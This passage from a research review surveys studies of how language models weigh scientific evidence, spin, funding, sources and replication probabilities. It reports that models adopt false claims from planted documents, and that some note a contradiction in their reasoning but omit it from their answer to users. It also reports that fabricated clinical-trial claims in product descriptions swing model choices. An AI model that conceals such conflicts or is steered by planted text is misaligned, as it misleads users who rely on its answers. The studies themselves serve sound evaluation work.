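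Journals later retracted 0.27% of papers with one retracted reference and 0.035% of papers with none. Part of the gap arose because retractions cluster in certain journals. Among papers from the same journal and year, those citing retracted work still had roughly triple the odds of being retracted. Yet 84% of the papers later retracted had cited no retracted work, and only nine of the 1,000 papers with the most retracted references were retracted. Many of those 1,000 were reviews, which have long reference lists and are rarely retracted. With reviews excluded from the ranking, the number rose to 22.

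In *Pub-Guard-LLM*, Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues (2025) trained a small open language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to predict from other clues whether a journal had retracted a paper. The clues were the title, the abstract, and ratings of the reputation of the authors, their institutions and the journal. The full dataset has 12,192 biomedical articles. A larger model wrote explanations for the training examples, and Pub-Guard learned to explain its verdicts.

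Chen and colleagues measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of retracted papers that a system finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. Pub-Guard averaged 76.2% on five test sets, against 66.9% for the best alternative. It also did well on types of cancer absent from its training data. Its score fell to 66.5% without the reputation ratings, so it relied heavily on the standing of a paper's authors, institutions and journal. The ratings also improved the scores of every other model that the team tested with and without them.

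That reliance is a problem because a good study from a little-known hospital could easily be marked down, while a polished company trial in a leading journal would probably pass. A separate method for detecting bias found signs of bias against low-ranked journals in 46.1% of the 2,192 articles it examined, and none against high-ranked ones. Chen and colleagues tried several remedies, including one in which two versions of the model generated arguments for and against each paper and a third made the decision. This reduced the number of bias cases by 30.5% and lowered the F1 score only to 73.5%. Giving the model related papers to compare removed 81.5% of the cases, but the F1 score dropped to 49.9%.

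The test sets were also very unrealistic, because about 30% of their papers were retracted. If Pub-Guard finds 76% of the retracted papers in such a set, and 76% of its warnings are right, it must wrongly flag about 10% of the other papers. At those rates, among 100,000 ordinary papers, of which perhaps 200 will be retracted, it would find 152 of the 200 and wrongly flag about 10,000 others. Fewer than 2% of its warnings would be for papers that journals later retract.

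Some of those 10,000 papers might still deserve suspicion, since journals never retract most false findings. But Pub-Guard's explanations can't show which ones. The larger model that wrote its training examples was told which papers had been retracted and instructed to make a firm case against them, so Pub-Guard may have learned to argue persuasively for whichever verdict it reaches. A chatbot could use Pub-Guard's score to decide which papers to examine more closely, such as by looking for a registered plan or another trial with the same result. The score is too weak to justify hiding a paper or telling a reader that it is unsound.

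## How models weigh wording, funding and study quality

A retraction check does not detect when the abstract of a published trial exaggerates the results. A chatbot may repeat the exaggeration, depending on how it reads the paper and whether it accounts for who funded the work.

### Abstracts with and without spin

Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, tested 22 language models on 30 pairs of abstracts from cancer trials. None of the trials had found a significant effect on a main outcome, but one abstract in each pair overstated the treatment's benefit. Boutron and colleagues had written the other, without this spin, for a 2014 experiment on doctors and cancer researchers. They kept the two versions within 25 words of each other in length and replaced the drugs' names with labels such as "treatment A".

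The models read each abstract separately and answered five questions on a scale of 0 to 10. When asked whether treatment A would benefit patients, they gave ratings that were on average 3.38 points higher for the version with spin, while the human experts' ratings had been 0.71 points higher. The increase was larger for all 22 models than for the experts. The experts also rated trials as less rigorous and less important when the abstract contained spin, so they seem to have been somewhat wary of it.

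The models could often recognise spin when asked. They classified 67% of the abstracts correctly on average, where guessing would give 50%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 97% correctly. But even the models that scored above 80% were more affected by spin than the experts.

One of the trials tested whether adding a new method to colposcopy, an examination of the cervix, would find more precancerous changes. The abstract with spin highlighted women with mildly abnormal test results, among whom the combination found more (14.4% against 11.4%). The rewritten abstract gave the result for all the women, 21.8% against 19.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4o Mini rated the likely benefit at 7 after reading the abstract with spin and 3 after reading the rewritten one.

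This example also shows why the 3.38-point gap is hard to interpret. Some rewritten abstracts contain results that the originals left out, so a careful reader could rate the two versions differently. The rewritten abstracts also tend to conclude flatly that the treatment was "not more effective", which could push a model's rating very low. The gap measures how closely the models followed an abstract's wording in either direction, not how much they overrated the treatments.

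Yun and colleagues repeated the test with 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, using GPT-4o to write the versions without spin. The gap fell to 1.99 points, perhaps because GPT-4o removed spin less thoroughly than the human editors had.

Spin also carried over into plain-language summaries. The 22 models rewrote the cancer abstracts at a US fifth-grade reading level (about age ten), and three models then rated the summaries. Summaries of abstracts with spin received benefit ratings 2.47 to 4.32 points higher than summaries of those without it, depending on the rating model. The gap was about the same for the abstracts themselves, and Yun and colleagues couldn't tell whether the summaries strengthened the spin. No people rated the summaries, so the effect on patients is unknown.

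The researchers then tried several changes to the prompt.

| Addition to the prompt | Gap in benefit ratings, cancer abstracts | Gap, other specialties |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.38 | 1.99 |
| The model's own earlier verdict on whether the abstract had spin | 2.59 | 2.00 |
| The correct verdict | 1.94 | 1.05 |
| An instruction to look for spin first and then rate the treatment | 1.14 | Some reduction |

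Chatbots don't normally have the correct verdict, so the last method is the most useful in practice. In the cervical example, it lowered GPT-4o Mini's rating from 7 to 4 for the version with spin and from 3 to 2 for the other. The rating fell more for the abstract with spin, as it should, but a prompt that made a model rate every treatment low would also narrow the gap. Every cancer trial in the test had failed on its main outcome, so the results can't show whether the instruction would make a model underrate treatments that work.

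### Summaries that broaden a study's claims

A model can also exaggerate the findings of an abstract that has no spin. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three changes: applying a result to a whole category of people instead of the group studied, moving it from the past tense to the present, and turning it into a recommendation. In one case, the original text reported that dulaglutide at either of two doses had controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 wrote that the drug "is an effective and safe treatment option".

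The table shows how often the newer models broadened a claim that a medical abstract had kept narrow. Peters and Chin-Yee tested some models with only one prompt.

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request to work step by step | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 57% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 58% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 51% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | – | – |
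| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 26% | 8% |

Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad claim across all the models, and made broad claims more likely in every model tested that way except Claude. Yun and colleagues had more success when they told models which fault to look for, though their models were rating treatments, which is a different task from summarising papers. The odds of a broad claim were also 76% lower at a temperature of zero than at 0.7. Temperature controls how random a model's wording is, and most chatbot users can't change it.

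Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with those in NEJM Journal Watch, a digest that experts write for other doctors. The odds of a broad claim were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The experts' summaries didn't differ significantly from the articles on this measure. A university press office might have made broad claims more often than these experts did.

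Peters and Chin-Yee used a strict counting rule. It included a change from saying coffee "did not" cause more irregular heartbeats to saying it "does not", which would mislead few people. They also didn't judge whether the evidence justified the broader claims. Still, broader claims in summaries could make sponsorship bias worse. If a company's abstract reports that its drug beat a placebo over 12 weeks, a summary that calls the drug "effective" leaves out the comparison the company chose.

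### Reading the document or remembering the trial

A model might recognise a well-known trial and answer from what it learned in training without using the abstract. Windisch (2026), in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, tested this with 250 randomised cancer trials from seven leading journals. Windisch asked three models whether each trial had met its main goal. Some versions reversed the reported outcome with as few changes to the text as possible.

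| Text given to the model | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| Title only | 82% | 88% | 79% |
| DOI only | 67% | 63% | 63% |
| Title and abstract with the outcome reversed | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| The reversed version with the trial's real DOI | 99% | 97% | 95% |

The last two rows show how often the models gave the answer that matched the false abstract. Giving the models only the DOI helped little, since always answering "positive" would have been right for 58% of the trials. The models followed the abstract almost every time, whether it was true or false. Retrieval can therefore correct what a model has learned, but it can mislead the model just as easily if the retrieved paper is fabricated.

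The models also correctly identified 96% to 98% of the 104 trials that had failed. Some of those trials' abstracts probably contained spin, which is common in reports of failed trials. The models may have done better here than in Yun's test because they were newer, or because the question was more specific. Windisch asked whether a trial had met its main goal, while Yun and colleagues asked whether the treatment would help patients. A chatbot could check each abstract for whether the trial met its main goal before answering a user's broader question.

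Users need to know when a document contradicts what a model would otherwise answer. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested five models on questions that each model could already answer correctly at least 80% of the time. They added a convincing document that supported a wrong answer, and also used two existing sets of such conflicts. On all but one set of questions, the models adopted the document's answer most of the time. Only about a third of responses mentioned a conflict. Gemini and two open models often noted the contradiction in their reasoning but left it out of their explanation to the user.

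The researchers also gave the models realistic tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet from a false document. Claude Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes tasks more often than the other models. GPT-5.4 refused less often, but when it did the task, it corrected the error more often than any other model.

Models may be especially likely to accept false claims in professional documents. Omar and colleagues (2026), in *The Lancet Digital Health*, tested 20 models with 3.4 million prompts containing false medical information, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center. Mount Sinai, which led the study, gives the figures as nine models and more than a million prompts in its article *Can Medical AI Lie?* The prompts used three kinds of text, according to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*: social media discussions, 300 invented cases that doctors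 had checked, and real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation inserted in each.

Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that the models accepted errors in discharge notes more often than errors in social media posts. Omar and colleagues also presented the claims with ten kinds of faulty argument. Most of these made the models less likely to accept the claims, but an appeal to authority made them more likely to.

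The professional format may be only part of the explanation, because one false line in an otherwise accurate hospital note is probably harder to spot than a health myth on social media. Testing the same false claim in both formats would better isolate the effect of format.

### Who paid for the trial

Sponsorship bias gives readers good reason to consider who funded a trial. In 2012 Kesselheim and colleagues published a randomised study of whether doctors do so. According to an NEJM summary for clinicians, 269 of the 503 internists invited read abstracts about three invented drugs, for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina. The researchers randomly varied each trial's rigour and whether its abstract named the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a drug company or no funder.

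The doctors had more confidence in the better-designed trials, but at every level of rigour they trusted company-funded trials less. They were about half as willing to prescribe a drug tested in a company-funded trial as one tested in an NIH-funded trial, according to *Physicians much less willing to prescribe drugs tested in pharmaceutical-industry funded trials* (Blue, 2012). Christopher Robertson, a co-author of the study, was concerned that doctors discounted even large, well-designed trials, which give a company fewer chances to bias the results.

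It is reasonable to discount even a rigorous trial somewhat if it has a financial conflict of interest. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* notes that readers can't easily detect withheld data, unpublished trials or ghostwriting. The Cochrane review described earlier roughly indicates how large the discount could be. Suppose half of the treatments tested work, and independent trials are positive for 80% of those that work and 20% of those that don't. Then half of the independent trials are positive, and each positive result has an 80% chance of being right.

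By the review's figures, about 64% of company-funded trials would then be positive. In the worst case, where all the extra positive results are false, a positive company-funded trial has a 63% chance of being right. The odds that it is right fall from 4 to 1 to about 5 to 3, which can justify giving the trial considerably less weight without dismissing it.

Later experiments found less effect on doctors. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a randomised trial among general practitioners, found no evidence that disclosure greatly affected their confidence. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* found no link between disclosure and how reliable Dutch psychiatrists considered a trial of a fictitious antipsychotic. Kesselheim's abstracts may have provoked a stronger reaction because the company-funded versions also disclosed the lead author's financial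 ties to the company.

No published study appears to have repeated this experiment on language models. Yun and colleagues used abstracts without author or journal names and didn't vary the funder. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested how models weigh biological results, not how they respond to funding.

For such an experiment, researchers could invent 50 drugs, so that a model had nothing to recall about them, and write 18 abstracts for each, one for every combination of three levels of rigour, three funding statements (public, company or none) and two results (positive or null). A model would read each of the 900 abstracts in a separate conversation and rate its confidence in the result and its willingness to recommend the drug.

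The null results matter because a company has little reason to exaggerate the failure of its own drug. A sensible reader would therefore discount a positive company trial but not a null one. A model that marked down both would be treating company funding as a sign of poor quality in general, while one that marked down neither would be ignoring the funder. A further set of abstracts could vary the authors' financial ties separately, and another test could place the funding statement at the end of a full article, where a model might overlook it.

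A second stage could use the psychiatric drugs that Oostrom studied. If a model properly accounts for funding, its estimate should be closer to the one that includes unpublished trials than the estimate from published company trials is.

### Trusted sources and repeated reports

Models do respond to other information about a source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two conflicting claims about an invented person, place or product, such as two different birth dates. They attributed the claims to invented government agencies, newspapers, social media users or named individuals. If *A* is one of the two answers, a model's preference for the source of *A* is

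P(*A*, with both sources named) − P(*A*, with no sources named).

All 13 models preferred a claim with a source to one without. Eleven preferred both government agencies and newspapers to individuals and social media users, and government agencies ranked first overall. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. Because the sources were invented, none had a record of accuracy that could justify this. The study didn't include scientific journals or drug companies.

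Repeating a claim from a less trusted source could reverse a model's preference for the more trusted source. Schuster and colleagues used further training to reduce this effect by up to 79.2% while preserving at least 72.5% of the original preferences between sources.

This matters for research because one trial can produce many documents. In the invented field described earlier, one positive trial multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by 10, which raises its probability to 53%. If a model finds the trial, a news story about it and a review that includes no other trial, it has only one piece of evidence. Counting the three as independent would multiply the odds by 1,000 and raise the probability to 99%.

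Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested whether models use such information or only recognise it. In their scenarios, two sources disagreed and one had been right more often in the past. The researchers asked which source had the better record and, in a separate request, which claim the evidence supported. They then swapped the two records to see whether the model's choice changed. In other scenarios, they varied whether the reports came from independent evidence or shared an origin.

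| Model | Identified the source with the better record | Change in choices after swapping the records | Change in choices after varying independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 0.7 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points | 26.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points | 55.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points | 70.2 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points | 0.4 points |

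Qwen3.8-27B almost always identified the more reliable source, but this never affected its choice. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 gave the most weight to independence. GPT-6 Sol gave it almost none, though it may have chosen based on the sources' records. So even if a model can name a trial's funder or trace two articles to the same trial, its advice may not reflect that.

Giving a model an explicit principle for weighing evidence can help it take sources' records into account. In two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, doing so increased the effect of those records by 39 and 47 points, compared with only listing the evidence in a structured form. A smaller Qwen model showed no comparable improvement.

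### Where product recommendations come from

Chatbots may recommend products for reasons largely unrelated to published evidence. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models to name a brand in each of 42 categories, from soda to cloud providers. In separate conversations, the models recommended brands and then picked one. The brand named most often differed from the one picked most often in 26 categories. For example, models most often named Nike for running shoes but picked Brooks, and most often named Chrome as a web browser but picked Firefox.

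Parikh traced this shift in three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. Each copy chose between the brand that most models named and the brand that most models picked. Training the models to answer questions changed the probability of choosing the picked brand by 6 points or less. The next stage, direct preference optimisation, trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. This stage raised the probability by 11, 16 and 24 points in the three models.

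Among the 260,000 training pairs used for Olmo 3, Parikh found only three in which the better answer to a request for advice named the picked brand. Parikh suspects that the brand preferences come from the AI models that judge which answers are better. GPT-4o rated the answers for one of the three models, Tulu 3, and preference training moved Tulu's choices 8 points towards the brands that GPT-4o recommends (90% interval 2 to 14).

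The training corpus seems to supply the candidates for a recommendation, and preference training changes which one the model chooses. Before any preference training, Tulu 3 continued "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts. Web search may not affect the choice at all. In one of Parikh's checks, Claude Opus 5.5 could search the web but didn't for any of the 42 categories.

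Wording that resembles scientific evidence can change a model's recommendation when the prompt includes product descriptions. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, asked three models to choose between one real skincare brand and nine invented ones with identical ratings, prices and ingredients. The models chose the real brand in all 670 trials. In one-to-one comparisons, an invented brand won about half the time when its rating was 0.075 stars higher.

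Chu and Hou then kept the ratings equal and added claims of clinical evidence, such as a fabricated trial with 120 participants, to an invented brand's description. The brand's success rate rose from about 4% to 73%. Stronger claims made Gemini and GPT-4o-mini more likely to choose it, but Claude's rate fell from 55% to 9%. A marketer could therefore influence some chatbots without running a trial or publishing a paper.

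Medical recommendations may follow a model's view of the evidence more closely. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,055 answers from 41 models about 19 invented patients with mental health problems. Twenty-nine of the models also rated lists of possible treatments for the same patients. The models mostly recommended treatments they rated well. But when asked about a particular type of treatment, such as medication, they more often suggested options they had rated below zero, usually with conditions attached. The study had no answer key, so it can't show whether the ratings were sound.

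Nobody appears to have traced drug recommendations through the stages of training as Parikh did for brands. Researchers could do this with Olmo 3 by asking the copy from each stage to choose between droperidol and granisetron for nausea. The published difference between these drugs disappeared once the retracted trials were removed. If the copies already favoured granisetron before preference training, the bias would probably come from the corpus, and better filtering might reduce it. If the preference appeared only later, developers would have to look at how they choose the better answers for preference training.

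## Matching a model's confidence to how often findings hold up

A chatbot that reads a study correctly still has to decide how confident to sound about the finding. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports that 55.1% of positive claims held up in SCORE's social science replications. The Brier score measures how well a model's stated probabilities match results like these. It is the average, over all claims, of the squared difference between the model's probability that a claim would replicate and the outcome (1 if it did, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better.

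Suppose a model gives every claim a 95% chance of replicating. Each success costs it 0.05², or 0.0025, and each failure costs it 0.95², or 0.9025. Its score is

0.551 × 0.0025 + 0.449 × 0.9025 ≈ 0.41.

A model that gives every claim 55% scores about 0.25, and so does one that answers 50% every time without reading anything. The confident model therefore does much worse than a model with no information.

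### Calibration and discrimination

The model that always answers 55% is well calibrated, because its probabilities match how often claims replicate. But it can't help someone choose between two claims. That requires discrimination, the ability to give sound claims higher probabilities than weak ones. A common measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen claim that replicated got a higher probability than a randomly chosen claim that didn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

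If 80% of the claims in the stronger half of a literature replicate and 30% of those in the weaker half do, then 55% replicate overall.

| Probabilities the model gives | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 95% to every claim | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 55% to every claim | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 99% to the stronger half, 90% to the weaker half | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 80% to the stronger half, 30% to the weaker half | 0.19 | 0.75 |

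The last two models rank the claims equally well, but the one that gives 99% and 90% has twice the Brier score because its probabilities are far too high. A developer could fix this by checking the model's past forecasts and replacing 99% with 80% and 90% with 30%. For the model that gives every claim 95%, replacing 95% with 55% could lower the score only to about 0.25, because strong and weak claims would still get the same probability.

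The Brier score can be split into parts that separate these faults:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

Uncertainty depends only on the overall replication rate. Here, uncertainty is 0.55 × 0.45, or about 0.25. Resolution measures how far the replication rates of the model's groups differ from the overall rate. In the last row of the table, both groups are 25 points from the overall rate, so resolution is 0.25², or about 0.06. The calibration error is zero, so the score is uncertainty minus resolution, or about 0.19.

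Chatbots usually express confidence in words. To apply the same check, a developer would have to record how often findings hold up when the chatbot calls them "established", and how often they hold up when it says they "may" be true.

### Correcting a single result for selective publication

Published results that only just reached significance deserve less confidence than they seem to. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, correct for this by dividing the likelihood of a result by the probability that a study with the same true effect would have been published.

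Suppose journals publish a study only if its z-value is above 1.96. Let θ be the study's true value, meaning the average z-value it would produce if researchers repeated it many times. The likelihood of a published z is then

φ(z − θ) / (1 − Φ(1.96 − θ)).

φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point, and Φ is the share of the area under the curve to the left of that point. The denominator is the chance that the study passes the filter. For a published z of 2.5, three possible true values compare as follows.

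| True value | Likelihood of z = 2.5 | Chance of passing the filter | Corrected likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.018 | 2.5% | 0.70 |
| 1.0 | 0.130 | 17% | 0.77 |
| 2.5 | 0.399 | 71% | 0.57 |

For a published z of 2.5, the correction lowers the best-fitting true value from 2.5 to about 1.0. A treatment with no effect then fits the result almost as well as a true value of 1.0 does, and better than a true value of 2.5. The correction matters much less for a published z of 3.0, where the best-fitting true value is about 2.5.

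The method is unreliable just above the threshold, because the filter leaves so little information in a result there that a wide range of true values fit it about equally well. For a published z of 2.2, the best-fitting true value is about −1.7, which would mean that the treatment does harm. One trial with a favourable result doesn't justify that conclusion. A sensible estimate near the threshold has to draw on other knowledge, such as how large the effects of similar treatments usually are.

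The answer also depends heavily on the assumed filter. If journals published one in ten of the studies below the threshold, the best estimate for a z of 2.5 would be about 1.8 instead of 1.0. Real filters vary too. Andrews and Kasy estimated that in experimental economics and psychology, significant results were more than 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. In research on minimum wages and employment, significant negative effects were about three times as likely to be published as insignificant results. For studies of deworming and children's weight, the estimate suggested that insignificant results were more likely to be published, but it was too uncertain to rule out no selection.

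Researchers can use replications to estimate how strongly publication filters results. Without selection, original results would be larger than their replications about as often as smaller, so a clear imbalance is evidence of filtering. Where there are no replications, researchers can compare precise studies with imprecise ones. This comparison assumes that the size of the true effect is unrelated to a study's precision, which is false if researchers run small studies when they expect large effects, as they often have reason to do.

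The correction also assumes that publication depends only on the reported result, and that the estimate and its standard error have not been manipulated. It can account for a researcher who runs several independent analyses and submits only the significant one, but not for invented data. A fabricated trial with a z of 10 would pass almost any publication filter, so the correction would leave its result unchanged.

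### From a p-value to a chance of replication

*How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (Vu and Faridani, 2026) uses information about a whole field to judge a single result. It estimates how true effects are distributed across a literature, including its unpublished studies. It then works out which true effects could have produced a given p-value and how often a new study of the same size would succeed.

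| Field | Chance of replicating at p = 0.05 | At p = 0.01 | p-value needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental economics | 25% | 40% | 0.00006 |
| Psychology | 22% | 37% | 0.00005 |
| Social science experiments in *Science* and *Nature* | 10% | 23% | 0.0001 |

These rates are lower than SCORE's 55.1% partly because they apply to a new study no larger than the original, while replication projects normally use bigger samples. Many published findings also have p-values well below 0.05.

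Publication bias doesn't affect this calculation, which seems to contradict Andrews and Kasy. Journals in the model treat all studies with the same p-value alike, so once the p-value is known, learning that a study was published adds no information. Likewise, in the invented field described earlier, 50 of the 95 positive findings were true whether or not journals printed the null results. Someone who knows how true effects are distributed across all studies can therefore skip the correction, but anyone estimating that distribution from published papers still has to allow for the unpublished studies.

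A finding can be unlikely to replicate and still probably be true. In experimental economics, a result with p = 0.05 has a 16% chance of reflecting an effect close to zero. A failed replication of the same size raises that chance only to 21%, while a successful one lowers it to 2%. But for the *Science* and *Nature* experiments, the chance is 76% before any replication. A chatbot should therefore not treat "unlikely to replicate" as "untrue", and how far the two differ depends on the field.

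Vu and Faridani checked their method on 70 studies that other researchers had already repeated, after adjusting for the larger samples. Its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.216, against 0.220 for prediction markets, in which researchers trade contracts that pay out if a study replicates. The difference is tiny, and the markets did better on the *Science* and *Nature* experiments (0.190 against 0.217). But the method used only each study's statistics and the pattern across its field, while the traders could read the papers and draw on years of experience. A chatbot could make much the same calculation from an abstract that reports a p-value.

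### Training a model to give better probabilities

In October 2026 Igoe and colleagues released EDB-Bio, a set of 96,000 biological hypotheses for testing how well models judge evidence. The hypotheses concern how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells depend on, and which genetic variants are linked to which traits. For example, a model might have to judge whether a drug lowers a gene's activity in one type of cancer cell from its effects in other types. The model receives up to 16 such results and outputs the probability that an experiment it wasn't shown supports the hypothesis.

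GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.75. But their Brier scores were not significantly better than the 0.25 that always answering 50% would give. Both models underestimated how often the hypotheses would be supported. Telling them to start from 50% improved their calibration a little but made their rankings worse.

The models also overreacted to individual results. As Igoe and colleagues revealed the evidence piece by piece, every untrained model changed its probability by more than the outcomes justified. The largest overreaction came from Qwen3, an open model, whose changes were about eight times too large when it answered without reasoning first. Some of the measured overreaction is noise, because a model can give different probabilities when asked the same thing twice.

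The researchers then trained Qwen3 with a reward of 1 − (*p* − outcome)², where *p* is its stated probability. This reward makes honesty the best policy. If 70% of hypotheses like the one in question are supported, the average penalty is

0.7(1 − *p*)² + 0.3*p*²,

which is smallest at *p* = 0.7. A model that answers 95% instead raises its penalty from 0.21 to about 0.27. The most accurate version produced a single number instead of text and learned from a different scoring rule with the same property. It reached a Brier score of 0.177 and an AUROC of 0.82.

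The improvement carried over only partly to new fields. When Igoe and colleagues trained this version on two fields and tested it on the third, it kept 70.0% of its Brier score performance on the drug experiments but only 26.3% on the genetic variants. Its probabilities stayed at about the right level, but it lost much of its ability to rank hypotheses. The level may have carried over only because exactly half the hypotheses in every field were supported.

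Real research is rarely so evenly balanced. In the full data on cancer cells, the cells depend on the gene in only 9.7% of the valid pairings of a gene and a cell type. Suppose a model trained on balanced data gives a hypothesis a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If only 9.7% of such hypotheses are true, the same evidence justifies a probability of about 30%. A developer would therefore have to reset the model's starting probability for each field.

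EDB-Bio doesn't directly test whether a model allows for publication bias. Its drug and gene data come from large screens that record every measurement, significant or not, so journals haven't filtered them. Its genetic data come from a catalogue of published associations, nearly all of them significant. But the correct answers come from the same catalogue, so ignoring the possibility of missing studies doesn't lower a model's score. A direct test would show a model only the published studies and score its forecasts against all the studies. The FDA's files on antidepressants would make such a test possible.

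### Forecasting which findings will replicate

People can forecast replications moderately well. SCORE organised a prediction market and a separate project in which groups discussed each claim before giving probabilities. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* checked both against 37 replications and found a median AUROC of 0.76 for each. The market classified 73% of the claims correctly and the groups 68%. The Center for Open Science, which coordinated much of SCORE, announced higher figures of 76% and 78%, but for each method it reported the measure with the highest score.

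A smaller test, *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026), was less conclusive. It found a correlation of 0.43 between market prices and outcomes, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.69.

Some early statistical models seemed to do about as well as people at predicting which findings would replicate. *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (2019) reported that one such model classified 71% of new replications correctly, with an AUROC of 0.73. Other researchers later trained a model on the text of 388 replicated studies and used it to score more than 14,000 psychology papers. *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* found duplicate papers in that model's training data and showed that its predictions correlated with features such as language style. If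 a forecast depends on style, authors can raise a paper's score by rewriting it without improving the research.

*Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes three AI systems built for SCORE to predict what human experts would think of a claim. Their predictions agreed modestly with the experts' judgements, but the systems couldn't tell claims that replicated from claims that didn't.

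In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) trained software traders on 402 past replications and had them bet on whether 30 new claims would replicate. According to a review on PREreview, the market's final prices were all between about 0.62 and 0.76, so it predicted that every claim would replicate. With human traders added, the forecasts were as good or better in four of the six fields, but each field had only five claims.

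The best evidence on current automated methods comes from a public contest that the Center for Open Science ran in three rounds. Teams could use any automated method, including language models. They received each claim with its key statistics, and hundreds of past replication results for training.

| Round | Claims scored | Share that replicated | Teams that beat a constant 50% | Gap in replication rate between the top-rated and bottom-rated fifths |
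|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 52% | 0 of 10 | 4 points |
| 2 | 130 | 55% | 15 of 15 | 45 points |
| 3 | 41 | 46% | 8 of 15 | 32 points |

In the first round, described in Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025), every team would have done better by answering 50% each time. The organisers then released the first-round outcomes as training data. In the second round, about 78% of the claims the models rated highest replicated, compared with 33% of those rated lowest. Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* sets a Brier score consistently below 0.20 as the level at which automated forecasts would start to be practical for assessing research.

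The first two rounds used SCORE's social science claims, while the third used studies of health behaviour. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* suggests that the teams expected claims to replicate as often as in earlier rounds, about ten percentage points more often than the third-round claims did. That can explain only a small part of the poor scores, since raising every probability by ten points adds about 0.01 to the Brier score of a calibrated model. With only 41 claims, much of the rest may be chance. Methods tuned to one field may also work less well in another, as in EDB-Bio.

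A selection effect slightly inflates the results in every round because they show only each team's best entry. Teams could submit up to three entries in the first round.

### Whether the models had already read the results

A language model may seem to predict whether a finding will replicate when it is reproducing a result from its training data. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (Saynova, Hansson and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a replication project that published its results in 2018. The models came out years later, so their training data could have included accounts of the replications.

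Saynova and colleagues had each model play a participant 1,000 times, rather than asking it for a forecast, and then ran the original statistical test on its answers. In one study, people said whether they would travel 20 minutes to save $20 on a cheap item or an expensive one. If the simulated participants showed the original effect, the researchers counted that as a prediction that the study would replicate. This method makes it harder for a model to repeat a memorized replication result, but the model could still have learned the original finding and answered accordingly.

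The main measure was the F1 score for identifying studies that replicated. Mistral 7B, a small open model, reached 0.77, and GPT-4o reached 0.67. Predicting that every study would replicate would score 0.78, because nine of the 14 did. Mistral's best complete result covered only 11 studies, because its answers for the other three were unusable. It classified eight of the 11 correctly, one more than predicting success every time would have. With so few studies, this is very weak evidence that the method works.

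The settings also changed the results. At low temperatures, the simulated participants gave nearly identical answers, and some effects appeared more than ten times as large as any in the human studies. Lehr (2024) reported a related problem in tests of ChatGPT, which could simulate known results but had little success predicting very new data.

The contest avoided this problem in its first two rounds because SCORE hadn't published the outcomes when the forecasts were due. Those claims no longer provide a clean test of the newest models, because SCORE's results came out in April 2026 and the training data for Claude Fable 5.1 runs to June. A future test would need unpublished replications and would have to block web search in case the results had leaked.

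A model that remembers a replication's result can't be fairly tested on forecasting it, but the memory can help a user. If a replication exists, a chatbot should find it and report the result, which is far more informative than any forecast. Forecasts matter for the much larger number of findings that nobody has tried to replicate.

### Reanalysing the original data

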